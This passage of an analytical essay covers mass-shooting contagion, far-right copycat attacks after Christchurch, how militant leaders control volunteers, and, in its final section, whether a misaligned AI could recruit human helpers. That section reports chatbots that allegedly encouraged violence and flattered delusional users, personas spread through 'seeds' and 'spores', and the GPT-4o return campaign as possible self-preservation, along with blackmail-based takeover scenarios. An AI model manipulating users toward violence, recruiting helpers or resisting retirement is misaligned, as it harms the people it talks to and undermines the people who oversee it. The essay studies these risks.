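| Brady Campaign | 3 or more people shot | 477 | 0.90 | 10 | 23% |
| Stanford | 3 or more people shot | 262 | 0.72 | 3.5 | 60% |
| Gun Violence Archive | 4 or more people shot | 2,669 | 0.66 | 2.9 | 90% |
| *Mother Jones* | 3 or more people killed | 92 | 0.46 | 1.8 | 2% |

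The Brady result is hard to believe, because it implies that about 90% of those shootings happened only because of earlier ones. Towers's team had used most of the same incidents and got 0.28. Boyd and Molyneux think the earlier model missed effects that last longer than a few weeks. Another likely reason for the difference is that Boyd and Molyneux assumed a constant background rate. If shootings become more frequent for any other reason, such a model has to attribute the additional ones to earlier shootings. They acknowledge that a changing background rate might fit better. In the *Mother Jones* list, 40% of the incidents came in the last five of 21 years, and almost none of the supposed contagion came within two weeks, so the model was probably counting the general rise as contagion.

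Diouane and Silver asked a narrower question, whether a gunman's death or survival affects what later gunmen do. In their full sample of 200 shootings since 1966, each attack whose perpetrator survived led to an estimated 0.34 attacks in which the perpetrator died at the scene. They suggest that survivors stay in the news longer because of their trials. But their model required every effect to lie between zero and one, so its intervals would have excluded zero regardless of the data and are little evidence that an effect exists.

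### Imitation after years

Studies of when attacks occur can't establish whether particular attackers copied earlier ones. *When severe violence becomes a script*, an article on media exposure and violence, distinguishes the timing of attacks from copying to explain why the findings don't contradict each other. The overall rate of attacks can stay the same while some attackers model theirs on an earlier one.

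Lankford and Jason Silva studied copycats among mass shooters. PsyPost reports that nearly 80% of them attacked more than a year after the person they copied, and that the average delay was about eight years. A model in which an attack raises the risk of another for only a few weeks would miss most of these cases.

A list of copycats doesn't show how many attacks imitation added. Some copycats might have attacked anyway and only borrowed a style, much as the robbers who admired *The Turner Diaries* might have robbed banks without it. Langman (2018), in *Different Types of Role Model Influence and Fame Seeking Among Mass Killers*, looked at killers who had acknowledged a role model. Most were drawn to the earlier attacker as a person rather than looking for lessons in method. *Mass shootings and the copycat effect* identifies 21 copycat cases in nine countries outside the United States between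 1999 and 2022, most of them in schools.

### From Oslo to Buffalo

The best-documented political example is a series of far-right attacks that Graham Macklin, a historian of the extreme right, has followed in several articles. In July 2011 Anders Breivik killed 77 people in Oslo and on the island of Utøya. In March 2019 an Australian who named Breivik as an inspiration killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. Five later attackers said the Christchurch attack had inspired them, and courts have since convicted all five.

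| Attack | Time after Christchurch | Deaths | Evidence of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poway, California, April 2019 | 6 weeks | 1 | He cited the Christchurch attacker and meant to broadcast his own attack |
| El Paso, Texas, August 2019 | 20 weeks | 23 | He declared support for the Christchurch attacker in the first sentence of his statement |
| Bærum, Norway, August 2019 | 21 weeks | 1 | He wrote that the Christchurch attacker had "chosen" him |
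| Halle, Germany, October 2019 | 30 weeks | 2 | He broadcast his attack, as the Christchurch attacker had |
| Buffalo, New York, May 2022 | 3 years and 2 months | 10 | He copied about two-thirds of his statement from the Christchurch attacker's |

None of the five attacks came within two weeks of Christchurch. In a model where an attack raises the chance of another for an average of 13 days, less than 4% of Christchurch's effect would have remained by the Poway attack. Only Bærum closely followed another attack in the series, coming a week after El Paso. The Bærum attacker posted a picture honouring the El Paso gunman and two others.

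The later attackers copied their predecessors' presentation more than their plans. They published a justification, named the earlier attackers they saw themselves as following, and in several cases tried to broadcast the killing. Some also copied the format of earlier manifestos. Breivik interviewed himself in his, a format he took from celebrity interviews. The Christchurch attacker copied it from Breivik, and the Buffalo attacker copied it from the Christchurch attacker.

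The Christchurch attacker murdered Muslims, while his admirers attacked Jews, Latinos and Black people as well as Muslims. Nearly all of this violence was based on the "great replacement", a conspiracy theory that elites are replacing white people with immigrants. Macklin and two co-authors, writing in CTC Sentinel, call the theory an empty vessel that each believer fills with his own hatred. Beam had expected people with shared beliefs to act alike without orders, but these men chose different groups to attack even though they shared much of a text.

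Breivik's influence was slow to appear. Macklin and Bjørgo (2021), in *Breivik's Long Shadow*, conclude that his tactical influence on later attackers was limited. Few militants tried to emulate him before Christchurch. *Monster or Hero*, a study of how the far right responded to him over ten years, finds that the Western European far right rejected him, while he won substantial support in Russia and eventually in online subcultures that began in the United States. In a self-exciting model, an attack has its greatest influence on the first day, but Breivik's standing in those subcultures grew years later.

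### Did Christchurch create the later attackers?

The El Paso gunman wrote that Latinos had not been his target before he read the Christchurch statement. Macklin notes in CTC Sentinel that this wording suggests the gunman was already considering violence against someone else. If so, Christchurch changed his choice of victims but may not have been the reason he turned to violence.

The case for a larger effect is stronger in Buffalo. The gunman there wrote that he had been close to suicide over the supposed decline of white people, and that Christchurch persuaded him he could fight it instead. He first planned to attack on the anniversary of Christchurch. In a private diary that he meant others to read after the attack, he wrote over a dozen times that he could no longer turn back, and apologised to future readers for delays. As far as Macklin and his co-authors know, nobody was reading it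 at the time. He seems to have imagined the kind of company that most lone attackers have had in person. But he also wrote the diary as propaganda, so it is not a reliable record of his thoughts.

Macklin explains the series with the sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold model, in which each person acts once enough others have done so. Suppose five men are considering violence. The first needs no example, the second needs to see one attack, the third two, and so on. Once the first man attacks, the others follow one by one. If the second man had needed two examples, the series would have ended after a single attack, although the five men would have been almost as willing on average.

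In this model an old attack still counts as an example, so its influence needn't fade within weeks. The model also explains why similar groups can produce very different amounts of violence. Its weakness is that nobody can measure a man's threshold before he acts. Macklin says researchers still need to find out why the process works in some cases and not in others.

### "Saints" and the Terrorgram prosecutions

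The attackers' admirers gathered on anonymous forums, especially 8chan, where three attackers announced their plans in 2019. Users called past killers "saints" and compared their death tolls like game scores. After El Paso, one user praised the gunman for reaching nearly a third of the "high score". Macklin thinks such talk lowers the moral barrier to the next attack, whether or not the users mean it. The company that protected the site from cyberattacks dropped it after El Paso, and it went offline for about three months. By then many users had moved to Telegram.

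Terrorgram, the network of accelerationist channels on Telegram, continued to venerate "saints". In September 2024 American prosecutors charged two people they described as its leaders with soliciting hate crimes and the murder of federal officials, among other offences. The prosecutors linked the group to the young man who attacked a gay bar in Slovakia in 2022. One of the two, Dallas Humber, pleaded guilty in August 2025 and received a 30-year prison sentence that December.

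As the charges show, American prosecutors can pursue an organiser who solicits particular crimes, but calling a murderer a saint is usually lawful. Prosecutors therefore usually cannot charge the many users who only applaud, although a would-be attacker may want that applause.

### Attackers with no clear cause

Imitation can also spread without a political cause. Police found no sign of a racial motive in Dayton, but said the gunman had long been obsessed with violence, including mass shootings, and had wanted to commit one. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Publications by Marc-André Argentino* lists an article that describes an attack in Allen, Texas, as a case of "ideological fuzziness", and another on nihilism and terrorism.

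Argentino describes the violence of 764, an online network that preys on children, as "remotely coerced". In August 2026 a member received a record 77-year sentence, according to CBS News' *Member of online extremist network "764" gets record 77 years in prison* (2026). People coerced into violence are not volunteers, so counting them as inspired attackers would exaggerate how much attacks inspire further attacks.

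### Would less publicity prevent attacks?

Lankford and Madfis (2018), in *Don't Name Them, Don't Show Them, But Report Everything Else*, want news organisations to stop publishing attackers' names and pictures but still report the rest of the story. They argue that many attackers want fame, and that giving it to them encourages others who want it too.

Evidence is divided on whether media coverage prompts further attacks. *What have we learned from the time trend of mass shootings*, a 2018 study, found that online coverage of the previous shooting was a significant factor in the incidence of American mass shootings. But it considered only the most recent earlier attack and couldn't measure the effect of social media. Fox and colleagues modelled shootings and coverage together and found that coverage had little short-term effect. Neither result helps much in understanding an attacker who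 discovers a predecessor eight years later.

Supporters of restraint can also point to suicide, where the evidence of contagion is stronger. *Quantifying suicide contagion at population scale* estimates that after the actor Robin Williams killed himself in 2014, the influence of suicide deaths on people already contemplating suicide roughly tripled. But a mass shooting usually takes much more preparation than a suicide, so a burst of news is less likely to prompt one within days.

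Withholding attackers' names also has drawbacks. An early, accurate identification can stop false rumours, like the ones about the Las Vegas gunman's religion, and prompt people who knew the attacker to come forward. Reporters also need to find out whether the authorities missed a warning. Five weeks before the El Paso attack, the gunman's mother called the police because she was worried about him owning a rifle. Lankford and Madfis's proposal would let reporters tell that story, but reporters might have found it harder to uncover if nobody had published his name.

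More seriously, attackers no longer depend on journalists. Only 22 people watched the Buffalo broadcast live before the platform removed it, but a copy one of them saved drew more than three million views on another site. After Christchurch, users tried to upload the video to Facebook 1.5 million times in 24 hours, and the company immediately blocked all but 300,000 of those attempts. The Buffalo gunman found his model through online forums and the Christchurch video, so a newspaper's decision not to print a name would probably have made little difference to him.

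Researchers are unlikely to prove from the dates of attacks that limiting publicity prevents them. If each American public mass shooting sets off an average of 0.05 more, and a rule limiting publicity halved that figure, the country would have about three fewer such shootings in 25 years, too few to distinguish from chance. News organisations therefore have to decide without proof. Readers lose very little when a report leaves out an attacker's picture and manifesto, so even a small chance of preventing an attack is reason enough to omit them. The argument for never printing his name is weaker, because the name is sometimes useful.

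## What control does a movement keep over its volunteers?

A movement can tell its volunteers what it wants and can praise or ignore them afterwards, but it can't correct a plan it has never heard of or punish someone it doesn't know. Leaders with a narrow political aim can lose a great deal from one badly chosen attack, while those who only want to frighten people may lose almost nothing.

### Why giving orders is dangerous

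The political scientist Jacob Shapiro, in *The terrorist's dilemma* (2013), argues that leaders can control their members only by communicating with them, and that all communication leaves evidence that the police can find. A group that wants more control therefore has to accept more exposure. Companies also have a principal-agent problem, but they can require staff to document their spending without risking a police raid.

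Armed groups monitor their members even though the records can help the police. Shapiro and Siegel (2012), in *Moral Hazard, Discipline, and the Management of Terrorist Organizations*, quote a note from the late 1990s in which al-Qaeda's military commander rebuked an explosives expert for taking 75,000 rupees for a family trip, booking tickets for 40,000 and keeping the rest. They also read 90 memoirs by members of armed groups. Of these, 57 describe significant trouble between leaders and members who wanted different things, and 25 mention monitoring that made the group less secure. In 1986 French police found a large store of documents belonging to the Basque separatist group ETA in a chair factory, and French and Spanish police used them to plan a series of raids.

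Leaders take these risks because members often want different attacks from the ones their leaders want. Shapiro (2008) gives three reasons for this in *Bureaucracy and Control in Terrorist Organizations*. People who are good at violence tend to want more of it than is politically useful. Members in hiding also know less than their leaders about how the public is reacting. And life underground cuts a cell off from other people until it comes to value action for its own sake. The leaders aren't always the moderates, though. Hamas leaders in Amman once authorised attacks when the political leadership in Gaza wanted to lie low.

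A leader can summon members of a cell to a meeting and at least try to repair the damage they have done, but he cannot do this with a volunteer. In one captured letter, a commander of foreign fighters in Iraq told a local cell leader to stop killing people who were not spies, soldiers or police, or else "people will start fighting us in the streets". He ordered the man to a meeting two days later.

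In Shapiro's formal model, the leader knows which target would help the cause most, and the operative doesn't. The leader can send him a message, but this makes it more likely that the government will identify someone and stop the attack. Even if the operative understands the message, he may choose a different target that he prefers. A leader who publishes his wishes avoids most of the risk of a private message, but the police and the intended victims can also read a public appeal, so he has to leave out the place and the date. He can publish his general preferences but not the specific knowledge that made his guidance useful.

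### A cell or a volunteer

Suppose a leader can either supervise a cell or publish an appeal that one volunteer will answer. A supervised plot has a 20% chance of going ahead and an unsupervised one has a 40% chance, which is close to the American figures for plots with and without foreign contact. If the attack happens, the cell hits the kind of target the leader wanted nine times out of ten, and the volunteer only half the time. The leader values an attack on the right target at 10. (The values and the rates of hitting the right target are invented.)

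The better choice then depends on what an attack on the wrong target is worth to him.

| Value of an attack on the wrong target | Expected value of the cell | Expected value of the volunteer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| 0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| −5 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| −15 | 1.5 | −1.0 |

In the third row, for example, the volunteer is worth 0.4 × (0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5), or 1.0. The leader should prefer the cell once his loss from a wrong target exceeds about 1.1. In the last row he would do better to stay silent than to publish, and each additional volunteer makes his position worse.

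The example leaves out the danger to the leader when the police arrest members of a cell. If he loses 1 for each foiled cell, the cell in the third row is worth only 0.9 and the volunteer becomes the better choice again. A leader under heavy police pressure may therefore turn to volunteers even though he dislikes much of what they do.

### Bin Laden's letters

Osama bin Laden's private letters show him struggling to control even men he knew. American forces found the letters when they killed him in Abbottabad, Pakistan, in May 2011. *Letters from Abbottabad* (Lahoud, Caudill and colleagues, 2012) examines the first 17 documents that the American government released, dating from September 2006 to April 2011. Bin Laden's public statements mostly denounced Western governments and the Muslim rulers he considered their agents, but in private he complained about other jihadists, whose attacks were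 killing Muslims and losing the movement its support.

In 2010 Osama bin Laden asked his aide Atiyya to draft a memorandum for al-Qaeda's regional branches. Their leaders would have to consult bin Laden before acting, submit their public statements to a central office and apologise when they killed bystanders by mistake. If they refused, al-Qaeda's leadership would apologise on their behalf.

There is little sign that bin Laden's efforts to control allied groups worked. In a letter, bin Laden or Atiyya told the head of the Yemeni branch, bin Laden's former private secretary, to leave the Yemeni army and police alone and concentrate on the United States. The branch kept attacking the army and police. Lahoud and colleagues can't tell whether its leader ignored the letter or never received it. The Pakistani Taliban didn't tell bin Laden about their plan to bomb Times Square in 2010. He followed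 the bomber's trial on the news and was dismayed when the bomber said he had lied in taking the American oath of citizenship. Bin Laden considered breaking an oath a betrayal forbidden by Islamic law, and he wanted the Pakistani Taliban to repair the damage.

Bin Laden also objected to *Inspire*, the Yemeni branch's magazine. According to an American official who spoke to ProPublica, he rejected a method proposed in one article as indiscriminate slaughter and worried that the article's bloodthirsty tone would harm al-Qaeda's image among Muslims. He still wanted mass killing in the West, but he wanted Muslims to be able to approve of it. The rules that Atiyya began to draw up with his support still allowed the killing of American civilians, the Daily Herald reported.

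The letters are a small selection from thousands of captured items, and they mostly concern organised branches, whose leaders bin Laden could at least write to. If he couldn't restrain his own former secretary, he had much less hope of restraining a reader of *Inspire* whose name he didn't know.

Some of the trouble was bin Laden's own fault. In public statements as late as March 2009, he had urged Muslims to overthrow their rulers, a year or so before he told the Yemenis not to try. Anyone who had only those statements could reasonably think he was following bin Laden's wishes. A correspondent in Riyadh also told bin Laden in 2006 that hiding had weakened his judgement. Shapiro's model assumes that the leader understands the politics better than his men do, but a leader who can't go outside or use a telephone may understand less than they do.

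### Australian volunteers who departed from the script

Islamic State's Australian supporters departed from its wishes in small and large ways. The man in the Sydney café had the wrong flag. In June 2017 a man who took a hostage in Melbourne said he was acting for both Islamic State and al-Qaeda, although the two groups had been enemies for more than three years. In another case, the plotters' contact in Syria rebuked them after the attack for their choice of victim and for not making a video.

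The wrong flag and the double allegiance show ignorance or indifference, but they hardly changed what the attacks did for Islamic State. The wrong victim is a more serious failure. It happened even though the group was in contact with someone in the plot, so contact alone didn't give it control. The rebuke couldn't change that attack, though it might have influenced a later one.

The group also didn't always want the same thing from volunteers, so a volunteer might satisfy one handler and annoy another. According to *Caliphate Soldiers and Lone Actors*, an Islamic State handler told a German journalist posing as a volunteer that he could leave out the video if he thought making it was risky.

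### Weak leaders and attacks on civilians

In *Explaining Terrorism* (2015), Abrahms and Potter tested whether groups with weak leaders attack civilians more often. They argue that low-ranking members have stronger reasons than leaders to harm civilians, so these attacks become more common when leaders lose control of their members.

Abrahms and Potter used three kinds of evidence. They first compared militant groups in the Middle East and North Africa, and found that those without centralised leadership were more likely to attack civilians. In an earlier account of the project, *Explaining Violence Against Civilians*, Stam and Potter (2013) put the sample at more than a hundred groups and add that attacks on civilians were equally common in groups whose leaders had trouble getting instructions to the rank and file. Abrahms and Potter then looked at American drone strikes in the tribal areas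 on the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan. When strikes weakened a group's leadership, its violence became much less selective. Finally, they studied the al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigade, a Palestinian group that turned to terrorism during the uprising that began in 2000. They conclude that pressure on the group's leaders had freed junior members to attack civilians, which those members had wanted to do all along.

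Each part of the evidence has a weakness. Groups without central leadership may also be poorer, less skilled or more divided, which could explain why they attack civilians, who are easier targets than soldiers. The drone strikes are better evidence, because they changed the leadership of existing groups. But members may also have attacked civilians out of revenge, or because the strikes had killed the people who knew how to attack harder targets. A single case study can show that the explanation is possible, but not how often it is right. The parts are more convincing together, since none of these objections applies to all three.

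Weak control makes attacks on civilians more likely only where leaders would have preferred to avoid them. Some strong leaders want to kill civilians, as al-Qaeda's did when they chose the targets of 11 September 2001.

The result probably holds more strongly for volunteers. A junior militia member may fear punishment even when his commander is in hiding, but a volunteer has no commander to punish him. Volunteers are also usually untrained, which gives them a practical reason to choose undefended targets.

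### Guidelines, rulings, praise and silence

A leader without a chain of command can still publish rules. In September 2013 Ayman al-Zawahiri, who succeeded bin Laden, issued general guidelines that told jihadists to avoid attacks on mosques, markets and other places where Muslims gathered. Al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch, soon to become Islamic State, ignored them, and al-Qaeda publicly disowned it a few months later. Adam Gadahn, bin Laden's American media adviser, had recommended cutting ties with the branch three years before the break, to protect al-Qaeda's reputation. The break may have protected that reputation, but it didn't restrain the branch.

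Religious rulings can be more precise than guidelines, and a believer may obey one without expecting anyone to check. Hadi Matar found out whether the fatwa against Salman Rushdie was still valid before he attacked. But a ruling binds only people who accept the authority of whoever issued it, and a volunteer who dislikes one scholar's answer can look for another online. People may also not know a rule, or the facts they need to apply it. The Times Square bomber had apparently never heard of bin Laden's rule about oaths, and bin Laden wasn't sure that the commander who had posed for a photograph with the bomber knew what American citizens swear to.

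A movement can use praise and silence only after an attack. Islamic State called some attackers its soldiers and, according to *Caliphate Soldiers and Lone Actors*, didn't mention incidents that didn't suit its message at the time. By then the attacker was often dead, so the praise could influence only later volunteers. Silence is also a poor way to express disapproval, because readers can't tell whether the group disliked an attack, hadn't heard of it or was protecting someone. Open criticism is clearer. After the Orlando shooting, al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch praised the gunman but told readers that he should have chosen other victims. But a group that criticises too many of its admirers may lose some of them.

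### The Earth Liberation Front

The Earth Liberation Front (ELF) is the best evidence that published rules can restrain volunteers. Radical environmentalists started it in England in 1992, and it became active in the United States a few years later. It had no members in the usual sense. Anyone who followed its three published guidelines could damage property in its name. Activists had to cause economic loss to those who profited from harming nature, inform the public about that harm, and take all necessary precautions against injuring any person or animal.

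By the mid-2000s the FBI attributed more than 1,000 crimes to the ELF and similar animal-rights activists, and none of those crimes is known to have killed anyone in the United States. The absence of known deaths is remarkable because nobody supervised these activists and many of them committed arson.

The guidelines only partly explain why ELF attacks killed nobody. They attracted people who objected to killing and put off others. An activist who deliberately killed someone would also have broken the third guideline, so the act wouldn't have counted as the ELF's. Luck played a part too, because arsonists can't be sure that a building is empty or that firefighters will be safe. Some activists were also losing patience with the rule. After a fire at a Forest Service laboratory in Pennsylvania in 2002, an anonymous statement in the ELF's name said its supporters were now prepared to use guns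 where necessary, though never against the innocent.

Activists needed no special knowledge to follow the rule against injury, but choosing the right target was harder. In 2001 ELF activists burned a horticulture centre at the University of Washington because they wrongly believed that a scientist there was genetically engineering poplar trees. The fire also destroyed rare plants that other researchers were growing for conservation. The ELF had no leader with better information who might have stopped them.

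Having no leaders didn't protect the activists from the police, because the most active of them knew each other. About 20 people, mostly based in Oregon and calling themselves the Family, were responsible for many of the largest fires between 1996 and 2001. One of them, Jacob Ferguson, agreed to help the FBI and secretly recorded conversations with his former accomplices. Arrests began in December 2005, and several of those arrested informed on others. In 2007 a judge sentenced ten of them to prison terms of about three to 13 years.

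Louis Beam's argument for leaderless resistance predicts this result for a cell of 20, and he would have recommended a cell of one. But volunteers can also expose themselves. In 2003 a Californian student, William Cottrell, helped to vandalise and burn about 125 vehicles in the ELF's name. Agents traced him through emails he sent to the *Los Angeles Times* about the attack. The second guideline, on informing the public, gave volunteers a reason to take that kind of risk.

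### Backlash and concessions

Timothy McVeigh hoped the Oklahoma City bombing would start an uprising, but it damaged the movement closest to his own views. The Southern Poverty Law Center, which monitors American extremists, counted 858 anti-government "Patriot" groups in 1996, the year after the bombing, and 194 in 2000. Congress also passed a new counterterrorism law within about a year of the attack.

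The bombing probably doesn't explain the whole decline. The movement didn't collapse at once, since the 1996 count was the highest of the decade, and some militias may have gained recruits from the publicity. Prosecutions weakened the groups, and many members lost interest when the disaster they had prepared for in 2000 didn't happen. Still, militia leaders had no say in what McVeigh did about the grievance they had published, and those who had never met him spent years explaining that they had nothing to do with him.

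Abrahms thinks this sort of failure is typical. In a 2006 study of 28 terrorist groups, he found that they had achieved only 3 of their 42 policy objectives, and that the successful groups had attacked military targets more often than civilian ones. In *Why Groups Use Terrorism* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2015), he argues that attacks on civilians make governments less willing to make concessions. His example is Japan. He says that after Islamic State attacked Japanese citizens, the public rallied and pressed for the repeal of the constitution's ban on war-making capabilities. The example is weak, because Japanese conservatives had wanted to change that article for decades.

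Other researchers have found that terrorism sometimes works. Eric Gould and Esteban Klor found that attacks made Israelis living nearby more willing to accept territorial concessions, although a very high level of violence had the opposite effect. Jakana Thomas found that African governments were more likely to negotiate with rebel groups that used more terrorism during civil wars. Researchers disagree partly because they define success differently. A rebel group can get a government to negotiate without achieving what it was fighting for.

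The more favourable findings don't transfer easily to movements that rely on volunteers. Governments make concessions to stop attacks. A rebel commander can at least promise to stop them, but a broadcaster can't because he doesn't know who is planning the next one. Even a government willing to make concessions would therefore have little reason to make them to him.

### When drift costs little

All this assumes that the broadcaster wants a particular result. A broadcaster who wants only disruption or fear belongs in the first row of the earlier table, where even an attack on the wrong target has some value and the volunteer is clearly the better choice. Accelerationists come close to this position, so they have less reason than Beam to care whether two attackers choose the same enemy.

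Islamic State had declared civilians in Western countries legitimate targets and asked for indiscriminate attacks on them, so a volunteer who attacked the first people he met was doing as it asked. The man who took hostages in a Sydney café did not have the group's flag, but he still brought the city centre to a halt for most of a day, and the group praised him in its magazine.

A movement can be harmed even by attacks that go exactly as it asked. *Caliphate Soldiers and Lone Actors*, by a Europol analyst, argues that Islamic State's leaders must have known that drawing too many countries into the war would endanger the state they were building. It suggests that European members may have pushed for attacks in the West before the leaders were ready. A broadcaster with no property or territory to lose doesn't face this risk.

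## Could an AI system mobilise human volunteers in this way?

An AI system that talks to millions of people could probably find some who were willing to help it. Chatbot users have already campaigned to save a model, spread its writing and gone to meet people it had invented. Relatives and victims allege that chatbots encouraged several people towards violence. But there is no public evidence that an AI system has mobilised volunteers for an attack to advance its own aims.

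The concern is a misaligned or rogue AI, meaning a system with aims its developers did not intend. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argue that until robots are as dexterous and common as people, such a system would need people to act for it in the physical world. It might blackmail some of them, or offer technology to a dictator in exchange for help. It might also try to sway public opinion through social media, the method closest to what a human broadcaster does.

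This worry predates today's chatbots. *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025) cites Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's 2013 discussion of advanced systems that learn to manipulate people, and Nick Bostrom's 2014 analysis of superintelligent social manipulation. Yet *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) finds that researchers have acknowledged the threat without studying it systematically. It attributes disagreements about the threat to differing views on how well AI persuasion would work in different settings.

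This question does not cover extremists who use AI to write propaganda, because they are pursuing human aims, or people who attack AI companies, because they are usually opposing AI.

### Allegations of violence

Most of the evidence linking chatbots to violence comes from American lawsuits, which Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) describes as a wave. Plaintiffs quote the worst messages, and most of what follows about the chatbots' role is allegation.

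One of the newest suits, which Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reported in November 2026, concerns a woman in North Carolina. ChatGPT allegedly fed her delusions that her husband was abusive and would leave her with nothing if they divorced, and then wrote her a plan for murdering him. In another suit, the widow of a man who died in the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what he intended, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The heirs of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old whose son killed her in 2025, allege that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her.

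In all three cases, the chatbot allegedly went along with a user's fears or plans. None of these crimes could have advanced any goal of the chatbot's own.

The case of Jonathan Gavalas is harder to classify. *Google Gemini was a deadly 'AI wife' for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Gavalas turned to Google's chatbot Gemini for comfort during his divorce and to talk about video games. He came to believe it was his conscious wife, trapped in a warehouse. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* reports that by late September 2025 he was allegedly following its instructions for missions to "liberate" it. He went armed to a storage area near a Florida airport to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot, allegedly under instructions to leave no witnesses. No truck came, and he killed himself a few days later. Google says Gemini made clear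 it was an AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis line.

If the messages are as his father alleges, they included a request to free Gemini. But an attack on a truck could not have freed a program that runs in Google's data centres, and the reports don't describe other users being given similar missions. These facts fit a story that developed in conversation between a chatbot and one deluded man better than they fit an escape attempt. Either way, a driver who had turned up that night would have been in the same danger.

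Chatbots sometimes introduce the false belief themselves. Micky Small, a screenwriter, was using ChatGPT for her ordinary work in the spring of 2025 when it wrote that it had been with her "through lifetimes", according to OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026). She thought this was crazy, but it persisted. CBS News reports that she twice went to meet a soulmate who didn't exist. ChatGPT did much more than agree with her, but it gained nothing from her trips. It may simply have drifted into fiction because she was a screenwriter.

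The best study of such conversations is *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026). It examined 391,562 messages from 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, meaning they flattered or validated the user. When users expressed violent thoughts about others, the chatbots discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 33.3%.

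Those percentages don't apply to chatbots in general. All 19 people had come to harm, only 82 messages contained violent thoughts, and a few users may have written most of them. The researchers also used an automated tool to label messages and say that such tools are imperfect. They mostly found chatbots agreeing with users to a dangerous degree, with no sign of a common purpose.

The Windsor Castle case of 2021 fits the same description. Jaswant Singh Chail's AI companion may have strengthened his resolve, but he had planned to kill the Queen months before he started talking to it.

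### People who work for a persona

There is better evidence of people doing unpaid, peaceful work on a chatbot's behalf. Adele Lopez searched hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts for *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (September 2025). From early April that year, many ChatGPT users announced that their AI had "awakened". They posted its long texts about consciousness and a mystical "Spiral", and gradually stopped posting about anything else. Some spread "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots. Others kept "spores", files that let a persona continue on a different model, or campaigned for AI rights.

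In CivAI's *Parasitic AI* (March 2026), Lopez says about 30% of cases led to such a project, whereas her first account had called projects "a very consistent development". She has estimated that there were about 10,000 cases at one point in 2025, a figure that TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* calls uncertain. If both numbers are roughly right, some 3,000 people took on work for a persona. They may not have achieved much, as *A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026), a blog post based on a report in The Verge, says many of the accounts drew little or no engagement.

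The most successful effort was the campaign to bring back GPT-4o, the model behind most of Lopez's cases. OpenAI retired it on 7 August 2025 and restored it within days, after users protested. An OpenAI employee said that many of the messages asking for its return were "clearly written by 4o".

That doesn't show that GPT-4o sought its own survival. Many users grieved for it as they would for a friend, which was reason enough to protest. People who use a chatbot for all their writing will also use it to write their protests. To show that the model started the campaign, researchers would need conversations in which it proposed the idea to users who hadn't raised it.

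Lopez considers several readings of the wider pattern, including that the personas are friends, parasites or the first steps of a hostile AI. She thinks the pattern is mostly parasitic but not deliberate. On this view, personas that happen to make people spread them become common, as chain letters do. In a follow-up, *Persona Parasitology*, Raymond Douglas points out that the parasite comparison has so far been mainly descriptive, and that the next question is what it predicts.

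One commenter on Lopez's first article objected that she had left out the users' reasons. The commenter saw nothing mysterious in users posting a persona's messages if they believed it was a sentient being in distress, and called this misguided altruism. Lopez largely agreed but added that the personas had also given people an inflated sense of their own importance. Both motives are familiar from human movements.

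The strongest sign of something more deliberate is that unrelated users, on models from different companies, ended up with the same themes. Some were upset to find elsewhere what they had thought were their own insights, so they probably hadn't copied them. But models trained on similar text could produce similar themes without any intent. Pollak's *Spiralware* also stresses Lopez's observation that many cases looked benign and psychosis was the exception.

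People were taking a chatbot's side before ChatGPT existed. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) describes Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google fired after he declared in 2022 that its LaMDA model was conscious.

### From a changed opinion to a costly act

Experiments leave little doubt that chatbots can change opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. Participants rated a British policy proposal out of 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The AI moved them 8.2 points further than randomly chosen members of the public did, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who had researched the issues in advance and could win up to £1,000. Coaching the debaters on the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap.

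The AI's advantage came from how much it wrote and how quickly. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters.

A second paper, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), tested whether people would also act. AI models asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other.

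The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Giving people information about the issue was one of the best ways to change their minds but the worst of eight ways to get them to sign. Across the 15 experimental conditions in the first study, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. With so few conditions, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, so a moderate link is still possible. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

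Appeals by human movements have worked best on people who were already close to the cause. An AI system looking for helpers would probably also do better with users who were fond of it than with strangers.

But signing a petition takes only a minute and an email address, whereas an attacker risks death or prison and has to overcome an ordinary reluctance to kill. The participants were also paid to keep talking, and Hackenburg and his co-authors think that outside a paid survey, the main obstacle may be getting people to engage at all. The researchers had told the models to persuade, so the results don't show whether chatbots would try to do so unprompted.

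No experiment of this kind could rule out a very rare effect. Suppose long conversations with some chatbot made one user in 100,000 willing to attack somebody. We would expect 0.15 such people among 14,779 participants, so the researchers would probably see none, but we would expect 3,000 among 300 million users. The real rate for ordinary chatbots must be far lower, since even the alleged cases are few. But we can't infer from an average effect on petitions how much a system could raise that rate if it were trying to.

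### A broadcaster that can answer

A chatbot can reach as many people as a broadcaster and talk with each of them privately, as a virtual planner does, but it lacks some of the advantages of both roles.

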